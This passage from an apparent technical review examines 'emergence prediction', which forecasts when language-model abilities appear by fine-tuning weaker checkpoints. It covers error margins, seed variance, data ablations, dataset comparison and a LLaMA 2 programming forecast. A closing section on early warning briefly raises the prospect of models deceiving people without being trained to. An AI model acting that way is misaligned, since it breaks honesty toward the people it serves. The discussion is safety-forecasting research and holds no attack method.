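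The main CoLA forecast also shows why a forecast's lead needs to be read together with its error. Its lead was a factor of about 1.9 in compute, and its error, converted to compute at the LLaMA 2 exchange rate, was about the same factor. The fit without the last checkpoint had a smaller error, 0.026 nats.

On GSM8K, the forecast worked with checkpoints up to 629 billion tokens, failed with those up to 419 billion, and worked again with those up to 210 billion. Snell and colleagues attribute the failure to noise, since the error of 0.110 is barely over the limit and much of the sampled range lies within it. That is plausible, but noise can also turn a failure into a success, and the lead of 3.9 depends entirely on the 210-billion fit. Counting only the successes before the first failure reduces the lead to about 1.3.

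Even 3.9 overstates the lead, because it leaves out the 3B checkpoints that were past the fitted threshold. The earliest of those had seen 629 billion tokens, three times as many as the checkpoint used for the forecast. Measured against that earliest checkpoint, the lead is at most 3.0.

### How much warning is that?

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold per year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. At that rate, a fourfold lead in compute equals a little over ten months. The reported leads equal about 11 months for MMLU, 10 for GSM8K, 6 for CoLA and 5 for CommonsenseQA. The permitted error of 0.1 nats, taken as a factor of 2.6 in compute, corresponds to 7 months in either direction.

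The usable warning would probably be shorter. Fine-tuning and testing dozens or hundreds of models takes time, and better training methods let developers reach a given loss with less compute. Developers also scale up in steps. If a company's next model used ten times as much compute as its current one, it could pass a threshold that was still out of range for a method that forecasts only up to four times the current compute.

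Ten months could still be useful to a developer deciding which evaluations to build. It is not much time for a legislature.

### Comparison with the GPT-4 forecast

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a much longer extrapolation. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's results on part of HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. At the current growth rate, training compute takes more than four years to increase a thousandfold. Snell and colleagues acknowledge that their own results fall far short of this and that high-stakes uses may need forecasts that far ahead.

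The two forecasts solve different problems, however. OpenAI's formula is

−average of log(pass rate) = α · C^(−k)

where C is training compute, the average is over problems, and α and k are positive constants. It works only if the pass rate is above zero, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. OpenAI therefore limited the analysis to problems that every model in the fit solved at least once, given a large number of attempts. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups according to how well smaller models did on them.

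For example, suppose the smallest model solves a typical problem once in 1,000 attempts, and the left-hand side of the formula halves with every tenfold increase in compute. The typical pass rate then rises from 0.1% to 3%, then 18%, then 42%. With one attempt per problem, the smallest model would appear unable to do the task, but thousands of attempts would measure its pass rate and give the first point on a smooth curve. Repeated attempts don't help in the same way when a model is guessing on MMLU, because they only measure chance accuracy more precisely.

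OpenAI's test was also stricter because the company registered its predictions before GPT-4 had finished training, whereas Snell and colleagues worked with larger models whose results they could already measure. The HumanEval predictions were accurate for most of the six groups. The main exception was the easiest group, on which GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

A thousandfold reach is unusual even for abilities that small models already have. The same report includes Hindsight Neglect, a task on which accuracy fell as models grew, until GPT-4 reversed the trend. On most of the tasks that Lourie and colleagues re-examined, scores did not follow a simple scaling trend. The HumanEval result is better read as an example of what is possible when scores scale predictably than as a standard that emergence prediction fails to meet.

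### One training run per model size

Because OpenLLaMA has only one training run per size, chance could affect both the forecasts and the thresholds used to check them. If a second 13B run, identical except for its random seed, had begun to succeed at a different loss, the errors reported above would change without any change in the method. (The seed is the number that fixes a run's starting weights and, usually, the order of its data.)

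Zhao and colleagues give the clearest reason to worry. They made 80 copies of a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and replaced the weights in each copy's last attention layer and output layer with different random ones. They then trained every copy further on news text mixed with 10% MMLU questions. One group of copies ended near 0% on MMLU and the other at 25% or above, but the distribution of training losses had a single smooth peak, with no sign of the two groups. With the same mixture, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached at least roughly chance level from every starting point.

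In that experiment, copies with similar losses could fall on opposite sides of a threshold, which is a problem for a method that measures a model's strength only by its loss. The result does not carry over directly to OpenLLaMA. The copies near 0% had failed to learn the answer format, while the OpenLLaMA checkpoints already score about 25% before emergence. Replacing two layers of a finished model is also a rough substitute for pretraining it again.

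Full pretraining runs have shown similar variation on simple skills. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* compared ten runs of Pythia at each of five sizes. Some of the smaller models never learned to continue a repeated sequence. At 160 and 410 million parameters, all ten runs learned to do so, but at different points in training. In Howe's experiment, 30 runs with identical settings acquired their ability after between 5,650 and 7,400 steps, a 1.31-fold spread. If models thousands of times larger vary as much, this spread would take up a fair part of a 1.9-fold lead.

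Evidence is mixed on how much the random seed affects scores on ordinary benchmarks. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that the accuracy of 1.3-billion-parameter models varied greatly across eight seeds, even when only the starting weights differed. *PolyPythias* (2025), a study of fifty pretraining runs, found benchmark performance largely stable across seeds. These results may be compatible, because *PolyPythias* summarises the runs at each size by their median and middle half, which hides unusual runs, and because seeds probably matter most for models close to a threshold.

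Averaging over several runs can make forecasts much more accurate. Van Adrichem and colleagues forecast GSM8K scores by giving weak models hints. Their average error was 10.2 percentage points with one run at each level of compute and 3.3 points with all the available runs, usually three per level.

The same remedy would remove much of the benefit of predicting emergence. Training three 3B models on a trillion tokens each would take about 5.4 × 10²² FLOPs, roughly the compute used to train the first OpenLLaMA model to pass the MMLU threshold. A developer with that budget could train the larger model and test it directly.

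## How the forecast depends on the fine-tuning data

The emergence law is extrapolated from a few hundred fine-tuning examples to the handful in a prompt, so the runs on the smallest subsets affect the forecast most. In the invented GSM8K example, a curve drawn exactly through the elbows for 234, 934 and 7,473 examples gives a few-shot threshold of 2.001 nats. If noise raises the elbow for 234 examples by 0.02 nats, the forecast becomes 2.050. The same error at 7,473 examples gives 2.007, about an eighth of the shift. An equal error at 934 examples moves the forecast nearly as far as one at 234, but in the opposite direction. A real fit averages over many runs, which reduces these effects but does not remove them.

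Small subsets also give the least reliable elbows, because the few checkpoints that rise above the floor do so by only a few points. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so the example's score of 6.4% after training on 234 problems has a standard error of about 0.7 points from the random choice of test problems. At the example's slope, that corresponds to 0.013 nats. The random choice of training problems adds more error. A sample of 234 may happen to include very few problems about percentages, for example, whereas a sample of several thousand will rarely be so unbalanced.

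Small subsets also make it harder to know when to stop training. On some of CoLA's smaller subsets, Snell and colleagues found that scores kept improving after the models had begun to overfit, so they used the score instead of the validation loss to decide when to stop those runs. This is sensible, but stopping at the best score tends to overstate it slightly, and does so at the data amounts that matter most to the forecast.

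### Leaving out data amounts

To find out which runs the forecasts depended on, the team refitted the law without the smallest data amounts, then without the largest, and then with only one of the two random samples at each amount. The table gives each forecast's error in nats. Errors above 0.1, which count as failures, are in bold.

| Runs used in the fit | GSM8K | MMLU | CommonsenseQA | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
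| All | 0.022 | 0.041 | 0.003 | 0.064 |
| Without the smallest amount | 0.014 | 0.022 | 0.051 | 0.071 |
| Without the two smallest | 0.047 | 0.025 | 0.087 | **0.634** |
| Without the three smallest | 0.005 | 0.001 | **0.988** | **1.513** |
| Without the largest amount | 0.022 | 0.034 | 0.045 | 0.036 |
| Without the two largest | 0.005 | **1.017** | 0.057 | 0.004 |
| Without the three largest | 0.016 | **0.332** | 0.089 | 0.044 |
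| First sample only | 0.006 | **0.244** | **1.557** | **0.179** |
| Second sample only | 0.026 | 0.073 | 0.035 | 0.034 |

The results on CoLA and CommonsenseQA fit the argument about small subsets. On CoLA, the forecast worsens abruptly. Removing the smallest subset, which has about 67 sentences, leaves the forecast nearly as good as the original. Also removing the next, which has about 100, makes the error nine times as large, with about 134 sentences in the smallest remaining subset. On CommonsenseQA, the forecast worsens more gradually and fails once the smallest remaining subset has about 900 questions.

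A forecaster would have had trouble recognising that the CoLA forecast was wrong. The forecast probably put the threshold too far away, because a threshold 0.634 nats too early would imply that several of the 3B checkpoints already succeed from a prompt alone, but the scores used in the fit show that they don't. In that case, the forecaster would have seen a threshold of about 1.20 nats and might have concluded that the ability was a long way off. The uncertainty estimate wouldn't have revealed the error either, since the middle 90% of the sampled forecasts missed by 0.577 to 0.711 nats.

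MMLU shows the reverse pattern. Its forecast fails without the two largest amounts of data but still works without the three smallest, even though the law then has to extrapolate from about 2,600 questions to five. Snell and colleagues note the exception but do not explain it. One possible reason is that the MMLU fit has only six checkpoints, few of which score above chance after training on a small subset. More of them do after training on a large subset, which makes it easier to estimate the slope that the fit needs to locate the elbow.

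The forecast for GSM8K passes every test in the table, probably because the task's threshold lies within the range of losses that the 3B checkpoints cover. The other three tasks are closer to a real forecasting problem, and the forecast for each fails at least two tests.

Removing runs lowered the forecast error in 13 of the 32 cases in the table, compared with fitting all the runs for the same task. Differences of a few hundredths of a nat are probably mostly noise. The team removed runs by a fixed rule, so better data selection can't explain the improvement.

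### One random sample or two

The last two rows of the table are the most worrying. Both fits use the same checkpoints, dataset and data amounts, and differ only in which examples were randomly drawn. Three of the four forecasts fail with the first set of draws, but all four succeed with the second. On CommonsenseQA, the two forecasts are at least 1.5 nats apart.

A forecaster with only one sample per amount could not have known which kind of result they had. Two samples are enough to detect a problem, but not to estimate its size well. For MMLU alone, choosing one of the two samples at each of the six fractions would give 64 possible fits, two of which are in the table. Fitting all 64 would require no further training. If the fits varied widely, the forecaster would know to draw more samples before trusting the result.

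Noise in the test scores is easier to reduce than noise from the choice of fine-tuning examples. Van Adrichem and colleagues, for example, had each model answer every GSM8K problem 64 times without a hint and averaged the results. This removes most of the luck in how a model answers, but if the fine-tuning examples were unrepresentative, only fine-tuning on more subsets can help.

### Fewer checkpoints

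Fitting a hinge requires at least three checkpoints. Snell and colleagues tried dropping the weakest checkpoints. They also tried splitting the last six into two alternating sets of three, one with the checkpoints at 42, 419 and 839 billion tokens and the other with those at 210 billion, 629 billion and 1 trillion.

| Checkpoints used in the fit | GSM8K | MMLU | CommonsenseQA | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
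| Last six | 0.010 | 0.041 | 0.075 | **0.118** |
| Last five | 0.047 | 0.032 | **1.165** | **0.130** |
| Last four | 0.080 | 0.030 | **1.734** | 0.076 |
| Last three | **0.159** | 0.013 | **0.986** | 0.039 |
| Every second one, "even" set | 0.019 | 0.070 | **1.663** | 0.033 |
| Every second one, "odd" set | 0.044 | 0.040 | 0.037 | **0.224** |

Six of eight fits succeeded with three widely spaced checkpoints, compared with two of four with three consecutive ones. Spacing presumably helps because three consecutive checkpoints may all fall on the same side of the elbow.

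The failures are hard to predict, though. The "odd" set gives an excellent forecast on CommonsenseQA and a poor one on CoLA, while the "even" set does the opposite. The CoLA forecast also fails with six or five checkpoints but succeeds with four or three. Using three checkpoints instead of eight would cut the GSM8K experiment from 104 runs to 39, but a forecaster could not have known beforehand from these results which three to keep.

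### What the runs cost

The main forecasts use 524 fine-tuning runs: 78 for MMLU, 104 for GSM8K, 153 for CommonsenseQA and 189 for CoLA. These counts exclude the preliminary runs the team used to choose the learning rate, the batch size and the number of warm-up steps, over which the learning rate rises to its full value.

The 104 fine-tuning runs are short, so together they take little compute compared with pretraining. If a GSM8K problem and its solution take 200 tokens and each run goes through its data five times, all the runs together process about 180 million tokens, while pretraining the 3B model took a trillion. Since the models are all the same size, the fine-tuning uses about 0.02% as much compute as the pretraining. Trying ten combinations of settings for every run would raise this to 0.2%. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, whose fine-tuning datasets were much larger, also describe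 the compute as minimal next to pretraining.

How much compute the forecast saves over training a larger model therefore depends on whether the smaller model already exists. A developer with a finished 3B run and its saved checkpoints needs almost no additional compute. A developer who has to pretrain the 3B model first uses about 1.8 × 10²² FLOPs, over a third of what it took to train the first OpenLLaMA model past the MMLU threshold. On CommonsenseQA and CoLA, where the method forecast only about twofold ahead in compute, the saving is roughly half. Training the larger model would also show directly whether the ability had emerged on every task, without relying on a forecast that might be wrong.

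Each new task needs its own set of runs. The four tasks averaged 131 runs each, so a safety team tracking 50 abilities would need about 6,500 runs and would have to choose training settings and data amounts separately for each ability. A large developer could still afford the compute, but it might not have enough staff time or training data.

### Choosing the sizes

Nobody can know in advance which subset sizes will be useful. Snell and colleagues first halved the data repeatedly, found where the elbow was no longer visible, and added more sizes near that point. For CoLA, they added 3/64, 3/128 and 3/256 of the data. The procedure is fair in that it uses only the weak checkpoints, which a real forecaster would also have.

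Keeping only the sizes at which an elbow is visible could still bias the forecast slightly. Near the limit, a subset is more likely to show an elbow if its examples happen to be unusually helpful. These lucky samples put the elbow at too high a loss, which makes the forecast too early. Drawing two samples at every size limits this bias. Small differences in judgement about where to stop also seem to matter little. In the ablations, stopping one size sooner would have changed the errors by less than 0.05 nats on every task, although stopping two sizes sooner would have ruined the CoLA forecast.

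### The kind of examples

The emergence law includes the number of fine-tuning examples, D, but not their content. Wang and Heckel fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on four collections of worked reasoning problems, using 1,000 examples from each. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, varied by more than 16 points across the collections. At the invented example's slope of 50 points per nat, a 16-point gap corresponds to an elbow shift of 0.32 nats, three times the permitted error, with no change in D.

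The comparison is rough because Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B could already solve many of these problems, and the real slope may be quite different. Such a gap would not necessarily make a forecast inaccurate. Better examples should move the elbow further for the same D, and the law can account for this with a larger k or α. The few-shot threshold does not depend on the fine-tuning data, so the curves for good and bad examples should meet as D approaches the number of examples in a prompt.

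A demanding test of the method would be to fit one law to each of two different training sets for the same task and check whether the forecasts agree. Snell and colleagues used only one training set per task. Their closest comparison was between two random samples from the same set, and the forecasts disagreed badly on CommonsenseQA. Mixing sources within one fit would be riskier still. If the small subsets came from careful experts and the large ones from cheaper annotators, the fit could not separate the effect of data quality from the effect of quantity.

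### Tasks without a training set

Many of the tasks people most want to forecast have no training set. Even MMLU lacks a proper one, and AIME, an American mathematics competition often used to test reasoning models, has no official one. Wang and Heckel also discuss MIMIC-CDM, a test of diagnosis from hospital records, for which clinicians would have to do expensive work to create new training examples. Dangerous abilities pose a further problem, because a good training set would consist of worked examples of the dangerous task.

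A forecaster may be able to use data from a similar task. Training on questions gathered for MMLU also evened out models' scores on ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues conclude that the data must resemble the task but need not closely resemble the test questions. However, they were trying to put models on an equal footing, not to forecast. Data that teaches little beyond the answer format might shift the elbow at first and then stop shifting it. The law would fit such a curve badly because it has no upper limit.

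### Choosing more informative runs

Since some runs matter far more than others, Snell and colleagues suggest borrowing from active learning, in which an algorithm chooses the next data point by estimating how informative it would be. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) developed such a method for ordinary scaling laws in *Spend Less, Fit Better*. It starts with a batch of runs that need little compute and fits the law from 64 different starting points, which usually yields several sets of constants that fit about equally well. For each possible next run, it estimates how much the result would narrow the range of predictions at the large target scale. It weighs that gain against the compute the run needs, carries out the best one, and repeats the process.

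The researchers tested this way of selecting runs on eight kinds of scaling problem, using 10% of the full experimental budget on six of them and 50% on the other two. They measured accuracy by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average outcome. Fitting the selected runs gave an average R² of 0.79, compared with 0.71 for fitting all the available runs. Fitting all the runs can give worse predictions because no formula is exactly right, and many runs far from the target can make the curve less accurate near it. This may also be why dropping data helped in some of the ablations.

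Emergence prediction suits this approach in one respect, because when fine-tuning one size of model, the runs that use the least compute are those on the smallest subsets of the data, which are closest to the few-shot target. In ordinary scaling studies, the runs that use the least compute are usually those of the smallest models, which are furthest from the target, and fits to the half of the runs that used less compute had an average R² of only 0.32.

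However, the savings would probably be smaller than 90%. The method begins with two and a half runs for every constant in the formula, so the five-constant emergence law would need 12 or 13 runs, a sixth of the MMLU experiment, before any selection began. If these were simply the runs that needed the least compute, most would score at the floor and provide little information. Li and colleagues also warn that their method may be unreliable when neither the early runs nor the formula reflects an abrupt transition. The emergence law includes such a transition, but the algorithm could locate it only if some of the early runs were past the elbow.

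### Preparing models without labelled data

Test-time reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for matching its own most common answer, could remove the need for a training set. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used 64 answers per question to find the most common one and raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024 from 12.9% to 40.2%.

Models that start near zero or chance accuracy gain much less, and emergence prediction depends on such models. Four of the models that Zuo and colleagues tested scored below 2% on AIME beforehand. Three gained between 0.6 and 2.5 points, and the fourth fell from 0.8% to zero. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of four-option graduate-level science questions, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B stayed near chance, going from 24.9% to 26.1%.

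Adding votes does not solve this problem. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for questions with two possible answers, more votes make the majority more likely to be wrong if the model is right less than half the time on that question, and more likely to be right if it is right more than half the time. A model that is right 40% of the time produces a correct majority in about 35% of cases with 3 votes, 21% with 15 and 5% with 65. Without outside labels, nobody can tell whether a large majority is right.

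Wang and Heckel begin with a single labelled question, which reduces the risk. Without it, Qwen2.5-1.5B learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its answers on MIMIC-CDM and scored 25.0%. When the question was included, training raised Gemma-3-1B, which had started below chance, from 21.9% to 42.3%. This suggests that Gemma had lacked familiarity with the task more than medical knowledge.

The two-step procedure has practical advantages over fine-tuning. Changing the labelled question changed its MATH500 result by less than one point. On GSM8K, preparing and testing a small model took 6.6 times as long as testing alone, compared with 32 times for fine-tuning on a large set of worked problems. The model trains on the test questions without their answers, but this did not noticeably inflate its scores. Models that Wang and Heckel trained on half of MATH500 did almost as well on the other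 half. The procedure is poorly suited to programming because two correct programs can look quite different, so a vote between them means little.

Wang and Heckel have so far used the procedure to compare and rank existing models, not to forecast when an ability will emerge. A forecast would need something to vary in place of the number of labelled examples, and the number of training steps is one candidate. A model trained for zero steps is exactly the prompted model, so the forecaster would not have to choose a value for D0. But the elbow would have to move smoothly as the number of steps increased. If training makes a model better when its most common answers are right and worse when they are wrong, weak checkpoints could get worse while stronger ones improve, and a single curve would not describe both.

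## Two uses: comparing pretraining data and forecasting programming ability

Snell and colleagues also used the method to compare two pretraining datasets and to forecast when a family of models would begin to solve hard programming problems.

### Comparing two datasets

Some abilities appear only in large models, so a developer comparing datasets for such an ability would normally have to train a large model on each. With emergence prediction, the developer instead trains a small model on each one, fits a separate emergence law for each dataset, and prefers the dataset with the earlier forecast threshold. Each law uses only one family of models, so the models within a fit still share their pretraining text.

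The test case was OpenLLaMA V2, a later series from the same developers, OpenLM Research. According to their description of the models, *OpenLLaMA*, V1 was trained on RedPajama, and V2 on a mixture of RefinedWeb (filtered web pages), StarCoder (program code) and four parts of RedPajama: Wikipedia, arXiv, books and Stack Exchange. Snell and colleagues fitted a law to the 3B checkpoints of each series on MMLU and held out the larger models.

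The pretraining losses of the two series are not comparable, because each is an average over different text. A dataset with a lot of repetitive code, for example, may be easier to predict. The team therefore measured every checkpoint's loss on the validation set of C4, a broad collection of web text, and used that loss to locate both thresholds.

| Series | Forecast (C4 loss) | True threshold | Error | 90% interval, sampling | 90% interval, bootstrap |
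|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 2.254 | 2.226 | 0.028 | 2.207–2.261 | 2.183–2.250 |
| V2 | 2.311 | 2.318 | 0.007 | 2.264–2.320 | 2.249–2.311 |

The law correctly forecast that V2 would pass the threshold at a higher loss, meaning earlier. The two sampled intervals do not quite overlap and the two bootstrap intervals overlap by 0.001 nats, so the forecast order was fairly clear. Snell and colleagues take the earlier crossing as a sign that V2's data is better.

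### Is C4 loss a fair ruler?

V2 differs from V1 in its tokenizer as well as its data, which affects the comparison because loss is averaged per token. If V2's tokenizer split C4 into 4% fewer tokens than V1's, two models that assigned the same probability to the whole text would have losses of 2.226 (V1) and 2.319 (V2), a difference as large as the gap between the true thresholds. If V2's tokenizer produced more tokens instead, the effect could hide part of V2's advantage. Snell and colleagues mention the new tokenizer in an appendix but describe no correction for it.

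The usual correction is to divide the total loss by the number of bytes in the text, which gives bits per byte. This measure also depends on the tokenizer, as Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) show in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* with untrained models that give every token the same probability. Such models have learned nothing and should score the same, but two published tokenizers with the same vocabulary size differed by 0.88 bits per byte on English text. Schaeffer and Koyejo also compared 85 trained 24-layer models that had the same training documents but different tokenizers, and found that bits per byte explained less than a tenth of the variation in GSM8K scores and even less on three other tests. OpenLLaMA's two tokenizers are probably more alike than most of these, so bits per byte would still have been an improvement on loss per token.

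Measuring loss on C4 also affects the two series differently. Together's *RedPajama Data 1T*, which describes V1's dataset, lists 175 billion tokens of C4 out of 1.2 trillion, about 15%, while V2's mixture leaves that part out. V1 models have therefore been trained on text much like the validation text, which probably lowers their C4 loss without making them better at exam questions. This would make V1's threshold look later than it should, so part of V2's apparent advantage may come from using C4 to measure loss.

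Even if C4 loss were a perfect common measure, it would not quite tell a developer how much compute each dataset needs before the ability appears. Suppose that, for the same compute, V1 data gives a model with a C4 loss of 2.20 and V2 data gives one with 2.33. The V1 model is past its threshold of 2.226, but the V2 model has not reached its threshold of 2.318, even though the C4 comparison suggests that V2 emerges earlier. A developer could instead forecast each threshold in the model family's own pretraining loss, convert it to compute with that family's scaling law, and compare the two amounts. The conversion adds its own error, which can be large, as the programming forecast shows.

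Some independent evidence suggests that V2's data is better. OpenLM Research compared 7B models from the two series, both trained on a trillion tokens, and found an average of 0.56 for V2 and 0.55 for V1 across 21 scores, which did not include MMLU.

### What one correct ordering is worth

A coin toss would put two datasets in the right order half the time. Snell and colleagues also found that V2 emerges earlier on CommonsenseQA, but they forecast emergence for both series only on MMLU, so there is just one comparison to judge.

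The definition of success is also too loose for ranking datasets. The true thresholds are 0.092 nats apart, less than the permitted error of 0.1. Forecasts of 2.32 for V1 and 2.23 for V2 would both have counted as successes while putting the datasets in the wrong order. The actual errors were much smaller, but they shrank the forecast gap between the series to 0.057 nats. Datasets that differ less than these two would be harder to rank.

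*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) allows many more comparisons. It pretrained models of 14 sizes on 25 datasets, which gives 300 pairs of datasets. Ranking the datasets by the scores of 150-million-parameter models correctly identified which dataset in a pair produces the better 1-billion-parameter model about 80% of the time, averaged over ten tests. Eight ways of extrapolating scaling laws did no better for the same compute. An emergence law would have to beat this ranking method, which takes little compute. One of the 150-million-parameter runs takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, around 1,300 times less than the 3B OpenLLaMA run.

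Ranking datasets with small experiments works less well where emergence prediction is supposed to help. Small models already beat chance on nearly all of the ten tests in the format that Magnusson and colleagues used. On HellaSwag and two other tests, small experiments were uninformative up to a certain amount of compute, after which more compute improved the decisions. An emergence law might do better on such tests, but one pair of datasets is too few to establish that. Snell and colleagues also didn't check whether a simpler comparison, such as the scores of the two fine-tuned 3B models, would have given the same order.

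### Forecasting programming ability

For their second case, Snell and colleagues chose a task that was hard for the models of the time. Meta's LLaMA 2 models almost never solve an APPS programming problem from a prompt, and even the 70B version scores only 0.16%. LLaMA 2 solves some problems on easier programming tests, which suggests that its pretraining text contained some code. They therefore expected that a large enough model trained on the same text would succeed on APPS, and tried to predict how large it would need to be.

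They fine-tuned each of the three models on the full set of APPS training problems and on two random subsets at each of nine fractions, for 57 runs in total. The smallest fraction was 1/256 of the data, or about 20 problems. Each problem comes with several correct solutions, and they kept all of them, so every subset had more training texts than problems. Fine-tuning moved the elbow towards weaker models, as it had on the easier tasks. This is the experiment's firmest result, because it extends the earlier finding to larger models and a much harder task.

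The forecast has less evidence behind it. It uses three models, the minimum for fitting a hinge, and four of the twelve forecasts made from three checkpoints on the earlier tasks missed. The fitted law puts the few-shot threshold at 1.361 nats, 0.139 below the 70B model's loss.

To turn this loss into a size, Snell and colleagues fitted a curve to the losses of four LLaMA 2 models, including a 34B version that they did not fine-tune:

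loss = L∞ + a/N^α

N is the number of parameters in billions, L∞ is again the loss that remains however large the model is, and a and α are fitted constants. The four losses, which the team read off a graph, run from 1.75 nats for the 7B model to 1.5 for the 70B. With L∞ = 0.40, a = 1.60 and α = 0.088, the curve passes within 0.002 nats of all four and reaches 1.361 at about 325 billion parameters, the published forecast. Trained on the same amount of text, such a model would need 4.6 times the compute of the 70B model, slightly more than the longest lead in the earlier tests.

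The two methods of estimating uncertainty give quite different ranges. Sampling puts the threshold between 1.324 and 1.386 nats, which corresponds to 244 to 509 billion parameters. Bootstrapping gives 1.285 to 1.393 nats, or 225 to 830 billion parameters. Snell and colleagues call the bootstrap interval marginally wider, which is fair for the losses but less so for the model sizes, because the curve is so flat here that a small reduction in loss requires a much bigger model. For the same reason, the usual tolerance of 0.1 nats is very generous. On the published curve, the forecast would have counted as a success if the true threshold were anywhere from 106 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters.

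Both ranges also leave out uncertainty in the curve itself, which has three constants fitted to only four points. Fixing L∞ in advance and fitting the other two constants shows how little the points constrain the answer.

| Assumed L∞ (nats) | Largest miss on the four losses (nats) | Size at a loss of 1.361 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.003 | 302 billion |
| 0.4 | 0.002 | 325 billion |
| 1.0 | 0.005 | 465 billion |
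| 1.2 | 0.007 | about 800 billion |

All four published losses are multiples of 0.025, so they are probably accurate only to about 0.01 nats, and every row of the table fits them within that margin. The low values of L∞ are the least plausible, because a value of zero would mean that a big enough model could predict text perfectly, and 0.4 is close to zero. If the real value is closer to 1.0, the bootstrap range becomes roughly 290 billion to 1.8 trillion parameters. The forecast therefore supports an estimate of several times larger than 70B much better than it supports the specific figure of 325 billion.

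### Can anyone check it?

The forecast is for a model with about 325 billion parameters trained on LLaMA 2's text. Meta never released such a model, and nobody else can train one because the text is proprietary. Meta trained all its later models on different data.

Code Llama is the most informative of them because Meta made it by training LLaMA 2 on another 500 billion tokens, 85% of which were code. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) puts code at roughly 8% of LLaMA 2's original pretraining text, although Meta did not disclose the exact mixture. *The Larger the Better?* (2024) reports that Code Llama 13B solved 10.3% of the introductory APPS problems and 2.2% of the interview-level ones on the first attempt, while LLaMA 2 13B solved two problems out of 5,000. Code Llama 70B solved 1.7% of the competition problems, the hardest level, which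 is about ten times what LLaMA 2 70B scored on the whole test.

Prompting and sampling differed between the two studies, but these differences can hardly explain a gap of this size. *Code Llama* (2023) also reports good results on APPS from instruction-trained versions, without fine-tuning on APPS or examples in the prompt. So a quarter more training text, most of it code, gave a 13B model an ability that the forecast placed at 25 times that size. This does not refute the forecast, which assumed that the text would stay the same, but such a forecast would have been little help to someone who wanted to know when Meta's models would be able to program.

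The largest version of Meta's next model, Llama 3, has 405 billion parameters, well within both forecast ranges, but *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that it was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, nearly eight times as many as LLaMA 2. Training it took about ten times the compute of the model in the forecast. The smaller Llama 3.1 70B is the same size as the largest LLaMA 2 model, and its instruction-trained version solved 7.99% of the problems in *ProBench* (2025), a test of competitive programming mainly in C++. ProBench is a different test from APPS, but the result suggests that Meta had passed the threshold at 70 billion parameters by changing the data and training for longer.

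The comparison does not hold at all for Llama 4. Meta trained these models on more than 30 trillion tokens, including images and video. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* adds that the data included public Instagram and Facebook posts and people's conversations with Meta's assistant. Meta's *Llama 4* lists scores of 32.8% for Scout and 43.4% for Maverick on LiveCodeBench, another programming test.

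Llama 3 also doesn't allow a fresh test of the method. It comes in three sizes, so holding out the largest would leave only two weaker models, and fitting a hinge takes at least three. A test would require Meta to share checkpoints from partway through training, as OpenLLaMA's developers did.

### Early warning of dangerous abilities

Snell and colleagues give safety as one of the main reasons for the work. They name deception, help with biological weapons and malicious software agents as abilities that might emerge suddenly, and argue that policymakers need time to assess them and prepare.

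The method suits this purpose for two reasons. First, it forecasts where scores first rise above the floor, and a model that solves 1% of the problems on a test is usually not yet dangerous, so the actual warning time could be longer than forecast. Second, the fine-tuning runs are useful in themselves, because if a weak checkpoint succeeds after training on 500 examples, anyone with that model and those examples can already obtain the ability, whatever the few-shot threshold turns out to be.

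The method is less suited to deception. Fine-tuning a model on examples of deception can show whether it is able to deceive, but the greater worry is usually whether a model will deceive people without anyone training it to. Knowing the threshold for the ability does not tell us that.

Snell and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning may be less effective for tasks that combine many skills, such as the long tasks that agents carry out by themselves. They point to earlier evidence that fine-tuning on many tasks at once with limited data often fails to improve a model's general abilities much. Suppose a job has four independent steps, and the model succeeds at two of them 20% of the time and at the other two 10% of the time. It completes the whole job in 0.04% of attempts. Fine-tuning that raises the first two steps to 80% brings this to only 0.64%, so a test with 100 jobs would probably still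 show no successes. The forecaster would then have no visible shift in the elbow to extrapolate, even though the model had improved greatly at two of the steps.

Results from software engineering are more encouraging. On SWE-bench, *Predicting Emergent Software Engineering Capabilities by Fine-tuning* reports that fine-tuning raised success at fixing real software problems from 5% to as much as 44%. Fine-tuning can evidently help a lot with a task that has several parts. But the models already succeeded 5% of the time without it, so this is an easier case than a dangerous ability that no model yet shows.

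No work published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have fitted an emergence law to biological, cyber or deceptive abilities. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research for AI safety, includes the method in its discussion of forecasting safety-relevant behaviour, but describes only the original result of up to fourfold. Its examples of dangerous behaviour, such as assisting with chemical synthesis, come from a separate study.

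*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) describes a different way to get early warning of uplift, which is how much more harm a person can do with a model's help than without it. Measuring uplift takes experiments with human volunteers, which can last months. The proposal is to fit a regression that predicts uplift from a model's scores on public benchmarks, use it for each new version, and repeat the human experiments only as spot checks or when the predicted uplift is too high. This would be much quicker than hundreds of fine-tuning runs. However, it has the original problem of emergence, because if no model so far has given any uplift, the best-fitting regression predicts zero for every future model.

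A warning system also needs a known rate of false alarms, which can't be estimated from the tests of the emergence law. Snell and colleagues chose their four main tasks because larger OpenLLaMA models were known to succeed on them, so "not within reach" was never the right forecast. Howe measured false alarms in tiny models by removing the necessary data or changing the architecture so that the ability could not appear, then counting how often the warning signal went off anyway. A simple equivalent for emergence prediction would be to fit the law on tasks that the 13B OpenLLaMA model still cannot do, and count how often the law forecasts a threshold that this model has already passed.

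## Giving hints instead of fine-tuning

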